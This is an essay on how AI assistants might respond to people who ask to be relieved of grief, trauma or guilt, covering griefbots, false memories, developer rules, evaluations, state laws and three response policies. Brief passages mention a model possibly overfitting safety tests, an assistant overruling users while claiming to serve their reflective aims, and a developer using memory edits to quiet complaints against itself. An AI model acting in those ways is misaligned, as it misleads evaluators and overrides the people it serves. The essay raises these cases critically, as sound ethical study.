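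Remembering the dead as kinder than they were can also leave a mourner understanding herself less well. *On Grief and Griefbots* argues that if we forget what the dead were actually like, we also forget what we were in relation to them. A daughter who forgets how stern her father was may no longer see why it took courage to leave home at eighteen. If grief is valuable for the self-knowledge it brings, as Cholbi thinks, she would be learning from a partly invented relationship. The essay also describes a possible benefit. Hearing an imitation of her father might remind her how safe he made her feel, and she might try to give her own children that feeling.

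### Griefbots with a therapist present

Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* that griefbots could be useful under supervision because they would extend what grief therapists already do. They do not recommend using current systems in clinics, and say that nobody has yet shown that the method works or is safe.

One proposal is to use a griefbot, a chatbot that imitates a dead person, in the empty chair exercise. In this exercise, a patient speaks to a chair as if the dead person were sitting in it, and the griefbot could reply. Another proposal is to make building the griefbot part of therapy. Therapists already ask patients to draw the dead or make scrapbooks about them, and choosing a dead husband's messages and describing his sense of humour for the griefbot could serve the same purpose.

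Hatherley and colleagues draw on the idea that people treat a griefbot as make-believe. On this view, the griefbot is like an improvising actor who has studied a part, and the mourner helps to write the scene. Many users describe the experience in roughly this way. Christi Angel knew she was using an AI system but felt that she was talking to her dead partner. Users can also stop treating the griefbot as only make-believe. Rebecca Nolan was building a chatbot of her father when she learned that her mother was dying, and part of her thought that if the chatbot worked, she would not have to lose her mother too.

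A therapist could notice this and stop, but a phone app probably would not. She could also choose patients who are likely to benefit and limit the number of conversations. After each one, she could ask which replies sounded like the real man and which he could never have written. This would help the patient distinguish him from the simulation.

One advantage of the empty-chair exercise over a griefbot is that a widow who imagines her dead husband's answer knows the words are hers. A griefbot's words come from elsewhere, so they could introduce false details into her memory. Making a griefbot seems safer than talking to one, because the material is her own and she has to think about what he was like. She might benefit from making it even if she never talked to it. Grief therapy already works fairly well without griefbots, so a trial would need to compare a griefbot with the empty-chair exercise.

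### Hiding, reinterpreting and falsifying

An assistant can affect the widow's memory by hiding reminders of her husband, helping her interpret the past more truthfully, or giving her a kinder but false version of it. All three may make her feel better tonight, but they differ in what happens if she finds out exactly what the assistant did.

If an AI assistant has kept a man's photographs out of a woman's slideshow at her request, finding out changes little, because she asked for this and can still look at them whenever she likes. Selective hiding can still distort her memory. If her phone showed her only holidays for five years, and never the illness or the quarrels, it would strengthen some memories at the expense of others. Letting her see a list of what was hidden would help.

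If an assistant helps an assault survivor see, more accurately, that she was not to blame, she can know where the idea came from, examine the reason for it and still believe it. The assistant only has to avoid adding facts. If it told her that she had fought back bravely, when she hadn't said so, it would be giving her a memory as well as an interpretation.

Imagery rescripting also works when the person knows the new events didn't happen, but an assistant would need to take more care if it turned the survivor's imagined rescue into a realistic video for her to watch every evening. Even if she never believed the rescue happened, the video could change her memory of the street or the attacker's face, which would matter if she had to testify.

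A false version is different. Suppose the widow was out of the room when her husband died, and she asks an assistant to help her remember holding his hand. It could write the scene, make a picture of it and mention it in later conversations. As long as she remembers asking for this, she has only a story about holding his hand. There is little wrong with that, and the story may comfort her, as the simulated grandmother comforted a woman who knew that its forgiveness was not real. But the story will become the memory she asked for only when she forgets where it came from.

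This makes her consent hard to sustain. People who agree to something that continues for years can usually change their minds, but once the false memory works, she no longer knows there is anything to reconsider. One night she may ask, "I was with him at the end, wasn't I?" If the assistant tells her the truth, it takes the comfort away and she may feel the loss again. If it says yes, it lies to someone who sincerely wants to know, and relies on permission she has forgotten giving.

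We often let people give permission in advance, which could be used to defend the widow's choice. A patient under anaesthetic cannot withdraw her consent to surgery, and Ulysses told his crew to ignore his orders. But the widow's false memory is supposed to last for the rest of her life, whereas the patient wakes up and can learn what the surgeon did, and the crew unties Ulysses after they pass the Sirens. The participants in Pataranutaporn's experiment had signed a form warning that it might involve deception, and the deception was easy to reveal afterwards.

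Even erasing a memory leaves more room for consent than creating a false one. If a treatment removed her memory of that night, she could keep a note saying that she had chosen this, and the memory would still be gone. But if she falsely remembered being in the room, a note saying that she was not there would destroy the memory or at least make her doubt it. She could avoid this by asking the assistant never to tell her the truth, even if she later asks for it. A competent person might knowingly prefer this, and those who think the choice is hers could accept it for her own life. But she would probably tell her son that she was holding his father's hand, which would mislead him without his consent.

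Most false memories from griefbots would not begin with a request like hers anyway. Someone who starts talking to a simulated grandmother agrees to the conversation, and perhaps to the general risk of mistakes, but not to each detail about a scarf. She can reject such a detail if she notices it, as the woman in the Fudan study nearly did, but she will have no reason to question one that fits well enough with everything else she remembers.

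## How an assistant should answer such requests

People who cannot tell which of a chatbot's replies are made up have to rely on those who trained it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some of the rules they train their models to follow, and American states have started to pass laws on chatbots. These rules and laws do not settle what an assistant should do when a person asks it to take away ordinary emotional pain.

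### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. It gives each rule a level of authority. Users cannot override a root-level rule, such as the ban on encouraging self-harm, but they can override a user-level rule by explicitly asking for something else.

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes user-level guidance on conversations about mental health. The model should acknowledge a person's feelings and help her feel heard instead of concentrating on "fixing" the problem. It should not give unrealistic reassurance, diagnose her, recommend a particular treatment or change the subject. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company also extended its rules on self-harm that month to cover delusions and mania, and added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages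 replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model.

These levels affect what the widow in case A can instruct the model to do. If she is tired of talking about her feelings and asks for a distraction, her request overrides the default and the model should help. But she cannot instruct it to take her sister's place.

The guidance suits the survivor in case B less well. It allows the model to give her factual information, such as what trauma-focused therapy involves. But after two years of nightmares, she may need someone to tell her plainly that the therapy is the obvious thing to try.

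OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now rests on five values for its models: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, who in case C would include the cyclist's family.

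*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to the widow. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond if she had more information or more time to think. In OpenAI's example, the model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

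Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples have such obvious answers that we learn little from them about difficult cases. The angry email seems to be one of these, since almost everyone agrees that it is wise to wait before sending it. But people who have thought hard about grief disagree about whether the widow would be wise to keep her grief.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI tested its October 2025 changes on three sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of replies that an automated grader found to follow the company's guidelines. Clinicians also compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

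| Subject of conversation | Complied, August 2025 model | Complied, October 2025 model | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

*AI craziness mitigation efforts*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the jump from 27% to 92% may reflect overfitting, which means that a model has learned to do well on a test without improving as much elsewhere. OpenAI's estimates from real conversations give this some support. Undesired replies fell by 89% in the first test, from 73% to 8%, but by an estimated 65% among real users. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94% in testing and an estimated 80% or so among real users. For suicide and self-harm, the two drops were similar, at 61% and 65%. The gaps could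 also arise because the test conversations were deliberately harder than ordinary ones.

The commentary's other criticism is that a high score shows only that the replies fit OpenAI's guidelines, which may themselves be wrong. The clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so a given psychiatrist might well object to more than 3% of replies when the automated grader passes 97%. A commenter under the article objects to a similar rule that tells Claude not to let users become emotionally attached to it. The commenter thinks this is especially bad for people who have no other relationships, and the same objection could be made to OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance.

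Anthropic uses a small model to scan conversations on Claude's website for signs of suicidal thoughts. If it finds any, a banner offers the user a helpline or a trained person to chat with. Anthropic found that its models from late 2025 responded appropriately about 99% of the time when a single message showed a clear risk. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. The results for longer conversations matter more for the widow, who is more likely to become desperate gradually over a long night than to say so in her first message.

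All these tests concern emergencies or unhealthy attachment, so a model could get a perfect score whether it tried to reduce the widow's ordinary grief or left it alone. OpenAI's advice against "fixing" things leans towards leaving it alone. But the company also wants its models to help people pursue what matters to them, and tonight the widow wants her grief to stop.

### Laws on AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only licensed professionals may do so. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes, but may not let it treat clients. The act exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

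Other states have passed laws too. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counted eighteen laws in sixteen states by 25 October 2026. Illinois, Nevada, Utah, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont passed the six that concern AI therapy or mental health chatbots. The other twelve require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer people in crisis to help. Three days later, New York's governor signed a law against a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion behaviour towards children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It takes effect in January 2027. States introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), so more laws may follow.

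These laws mostly govern who may provide therapy, what a chatbot must disclose and what it must do in a crisis. Helping a widow through a bad night involves none of these, unless a court decides it counts as therapy. An assistant that led her through her memory of her husband's death, as grief therapists do, would be more likely to count as providing therapy than one that suggested getting up when she can't sleep. A company worried about breaking these laws might train its model not to discuss grief, which would most hurt people who cannot afford a therapist.

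### Three policies

A developer still has to train its model to respond to the widow in some way. One policy is to do what users ask unless this would endanger their lives or harm someone else. A reason to do so is that the widow knows her marriage, her health and her obligations, while the assistant has only what she has typed. If it refuses, she may drink to numb her grief instead. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that if OpenAI trained its models to obey only the instructions that fit the company's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for an enormous number of people.

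A second policy is to decline to reduce pain that fits the situation and offer company instead. Good friends often do this when they bring a widow food and sit with her without trying to make her forget her loss. If grief and guilt help people take in what has happened, an assistant that talks someone out of them leaves that person understanding less, perhaps without noticing. The policy would also restrain companies that profit when their products make people feel better quickly. Its weakness is that a chatbot, unlike a friend, can keep the widow company all night, every night, and she might begin to rely on it emotionally.

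The third policy is to help people towards aims they would endorse on reflection. People often ask for one thing in order to get another. The widow who wants her grief to stop may mainly want to sleep, and the driver who wants to feel less guilty may mainly want to be able to face his children. An assistant that learns this can give them more of what they want than one that takes their words literally. The risk is that the assistant will use "on reflection" as an excuse to overrule people. To avoid this, it has to ask the person instead of guessing her answer, and accept what she says. It also has to ask before any edit, because afterwards she might approve of almost anything it had done.

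Gabriel and colleagues hold that an assistant can go wrong by unduly favouring the user, the developer or society. In a related 2024 paper, *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini and colleagues identify benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care as what makes relationships between people appropriate, and apply the same standards to assistants. The first policy respects autonomy but may neglect care, because it gives a distressed person whatever she asked for and nothing more. The second may fail to respect autonomy. The third can satisfy all four standards, though it requires asking questions of someone who is already exhausted.

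### Replies to the widow

At four in the morning, three weeks after her husband's death, the widow writes that she wants her grief to stop. Under the first policy, an assistant might reply:

> I can't stop it completely, but we can make tonight easier. Shall I hide his photographs until Sunday? Then you could tell me what you're planting this spring, and we'll talk about that until you're sleepy.

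Under the second policy, it might write:

> It's only been three weeks, so I won't try to make you miss him less. But you can talk to me about him for as long as you like. What would he have been doing at this hour?

Under the third:

> Which is worse right now, being awake or being without him? If it's being awake, it might help to get up and sit somewhere warm until you feel sleepy. Missing him will probably get easier too, though I can't say when. Could your sister come over tomorrow?

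The first reply may be just what she needs tonight, but it would be bad for her to get it every night until spring. The second treats her husband as worth talking about, but it may also keep her up until dawn. The third offers something practical and mentions someone who could be with her in person, though it takes a little more thought from her than the others do.

Suppose she answers that she can bear being awake but wants to stop missing him. An assistant following the first policy would hide more photographs and keep her distracted. Under the second, it would still decline. Under the third, it would tell her that she may later be glad she went on missing him, and suggest waiting a few weeks. If she still wanted the same thing then, it would help her in ways she could undo. She would then get the same help as under the first policy, but only after a conversation and a delay.

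### Replies to the survivor

The policies hardly differ on the survivor's nightmares. She is in no danger in her bedroom, so even an assistant that declines to reduce fitting pain can help her with the terror. Under any of the three it could write:

> Nobody can remove the memory, but you may not have to go on having these nightmares. In some therapies, a trained therapist helps people go back over what happened until it frightens them less. That's upsetting, and it doesn't help everyone, but it helps many people. If there's a police case, or you might want one, I'd suggest speaking to a lawyer before you start. Would you like help finding a therapist?

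This describes a kind of treatment without prescribing it, so it should fit OpenAI's 2025 guidance. It also corrects her belief that erasing the memory is the only way to get relief.

The policies would also differ if she asked an assistant to plan every journey to avoid the street where the assault happened. An assistant following the first policy would do this for years, while one following the third would plan tonight's route and mention that avoiding the street for good may keep the fear going.

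Or she may want to stop hating the man who attacked her. Her hatred, or at least her anger, is a fitting response to what he did, so the second policy forbids helping her to lose it. That seems harsh, because she would have to keep feeling something that may do her no good and that he will never know about. An assistant following the third policy would ask how the anger affects her. If it makes her short with her children, she has a good reason to want less of it, but if it will help her endure the trial, she may prefer to keep it until the verdict.

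### Replies to the driver

The driver writes, "Tell me it wasn't my fault." An assistant that simply did as he asked would tell him it wasn't. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that users can override only by an explicit instruction, so that any departure from the truth is open. This works well for fiction, such as a short story in which a cyclist swerves. But the driver is asking for something he can believe, and he might repeat it to his insurer, so the cyclist's family have grounds to object even under the first policy.

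An assistant following the third policy might reply:

> From what you've told me, you looked away and a man died. I can't say it wasn't your fault, but it wasn't murder. Have you told the police exactly what happened? If you have, we can work on how to stop going over it every night. If you left something out, I think a better place to start would be a lawyer, who can help you put that right.

The assistant says "from what you've told me" because it has heard only his side. He may be hiding something, or blaming himself for a crash that nobody could have prevented.

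Under the second policy, the assistant could also dispute the word "murderer" and help him sleep, because carelessness doesn't warrant that much self-hatred. But it wouldn't try to ease the rest of his guilt, even if it lasted for life. If he has confessed, apologised and changed how he drives, and still feels sick with guilt ten years later, the assistant would still offer him only company.

| Request | Do what the user asks | Decline to reduce fitting pain | Help towards considered aims |
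|---|---|---|---|
| Widow: sleep | Help | Help | Help |
| Widow: stop missing him | Help now | Decline and keep her company | Suggest waiting, then help |
| Survivor: end the nightmares | Help | Help | Help |
| Survivor: stop being angry | Help now | Decline | Ask what the anger does for her, then help if she still wants it |
| Driver: stop calling himself a murderer | Help | Help | Help |
| Driver: lose his guilt before telling the truth | Help unless it harms the family | Decline | Help him tell the truth first |
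| Driver: lose his guilt after making amends | Help | Decline if the guilt still fits | Help |

The policies lead to the same answer when the pain is excessive or does the person no good, which probably covers most of what people in these situations need. They differ when someone wants to lose a painful feeling that fits what happened. There, the third policy gives the most sensible answers, as long as the assistant doesn't keep asking questions until it hears the answer it prefers.

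### Facts that should change the answer

Whatever its policy on these requests, an assistant should consider how long ago the event happened and the person's ability to cope. A widow who still can't work or see her friends eighteen months after her husband died needs an assessment more than a discussion of the value of grief.

An assistant should consider the risk of suicide before anything else, and people often express it indirectly. A widow who says "I just want to be with him" may only miss her husband, or she may be planning an overdose. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should respond to indirect signs as well as explicit ones when the context suggests real danger. If her meaning is unclear, the assistant should ask her directly whether she is thinking of killing herself.

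The user's age affects who else should be involved. Suppose a seventeen-year-old boy whose father died three weeks ago sends the same message as the widow. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults when there are credible risks. That is usually right, but his mother is grieving too, and he may be writing to a chatbot because he doesn't want to upset her, so the assistant could suggest an uncle or a teacher. Anthropic does not allow users under 18 and closes accounts it confirms belong to them, so he might lose the conversation if he told Claude his age.

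Companies also have to guess users' ages. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* says that when a user's age is uncertain, the system applies the protections for teenagers and lets adults prove their age. This is a minor nuisance for most adults, but a grieving widow might end the conversation if she is asked to prove her age at four in the morning.

An assistant can act more freely when the user can undo what it does. In its latest revision, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change. If the widow wrote, "Delete all his messages and don't ask me if I'm sure," the model might no longer be required to ask. It would be safer if the phone itself kept deleted messages for a month, whatever she told the assistant.

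Other people may have a claim on what a user wants to delete. A woman's phone may hold the only videos of her husband reading to their four-year-old son, who is too young to ask for them. An assistant should mention this before removing anything, and offer to send copies to someone who will keep them for the boy.

Relief that depends on a falsehood is the easiest kind to refuse, because the assistant can nearly always offer something true instead. If a widow wants to be told that her husband didn't suffer, and nobody knows whether he did, the assistant can say that nobody knows and that the nurse who was with him might be able to describe his last hour.

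The assistant can learn most of these facts only by asking or by remembering earlier conversations. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's latest Spec has a section on how memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. If the assistant already knows when the husband died, it can spare the widow the question. But it should notice when the context has changed. If she asks two years later what to cook for a man she has invited to dinner, she may not want to be reminded of her husband's death.

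### One policy for hundreds of millions of people

A priest who gives bad advice about grief affects one parish, but OpenAI says ChatGPT interacts with hundreds of millions of people, so even rare problems affect many of them. The company estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, which is 150,000 people for every 100 million users. If a million mourners a month asked the same assistant to stop their grief and it misjudged 2% of them, it would give 20,000 wrong answers a month, perhaps all wrong in the same way. Priests and friends make mistakes too, but their mistakes differ from person to person, and a mourner who gets bad advice from one can ask another.

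If many people use the same assistant, it could also make mourning more uniform. Many Jewish families stay at home for seven days after a funeral and receive visitors. In Mexico, families bring food and flowers to the graves every November. These customs give mourners something to do and people to do it with. If an assistant suggests writing a letter to the dead to everyone who asks, letter-writing could gradually replace such customs, most easily where they are already weak. This is speculation, but something similar has happened before. Many people who have never read the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross expect grief to come in five stages, and worry when theirs doesn't. Unlike a book, an assistant can ask what a mourner's family usually does.

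It would be more serious if everyone came to grieve the same amount. If assistants could reliably shorten mourning, employers might start to expect widows back within a week, and a woman who wanted to grieve for longer would have to explain herself. This counts against doing whatever each user asks, since millions of reasonable requests could together make it harder for others to choose longer grief. But an assistant that declined to ease fitting grief for anyone would push everyone the other way, and one company would be imposing a contested view of grief on Stoics, Catholics and people who have never thought about it. An assistant that asks people what they want, and acts on the answers, is less likely to push them all in one direction.

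### The exact and safe edit

Suppose an assistant could immediately remove the widow's longing, the survivor's terror or the driver's guilt on request, without any risk and without changing anything else.

Many of the reasons for caution would disappear. Nobody would lose details by accident, drop out of a distressing therapy or spend a year of evenings with a chatbot. Hardly any objection would remain to removing the survivor's terror, since she would keep the facts and her horror at what was done to her. A jury might wonder why she is so calm, but her lawyer could explain it. There would still be an objection to erasing the memory itself, because even a precise method would leave her ignorant of something that shaped two years of her life.

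The driver's edit is harder to defend. Suppose a friend asks him a year later why he no longer feels guilty. If conversation eased his guilt, he might answer that he told the truth, wrote to the family and never touches his phone in the car. If he had the edit on the first night, he could say only that he had his guilt removed. The friend would be right to find this unsatisfactory, because nothing has happened to make guilt less appropriate. He would also still owe the family a sincere apology, however safe the edit is. But if he has already done everything he can, the edit only does what a good conversation might have done in time, and it is hard to see why he should have to wait.

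Even an exact edit would cause the loss that worries Moller and Cholbi, because it would take away the widow's longing without teaching her anything about her marriage. She can reasonably decide that this loss matters less to her than the pain. Her contentment afterwards would be poor evidence that she had chosen well, even if the edit was safe. But a perfect edit would still be available in six months, so by waiting she would lose only the relief in the meantime. An assistant could tell her this and leave the decision to her.

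It would also matter who offers the edit. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users grieved for it and many were angry with the company. With a perfect edit, a developer could offer to remove both the grief and the anger. Each user might gladly accept and feel better, and the company would get fewer complaints. The edit would be just as safe, but the offer would serve the developer at least as much as the user. Someone independent of the developer should therefore decide which edits an assistant may suggest, even if users remain free to ask for others.
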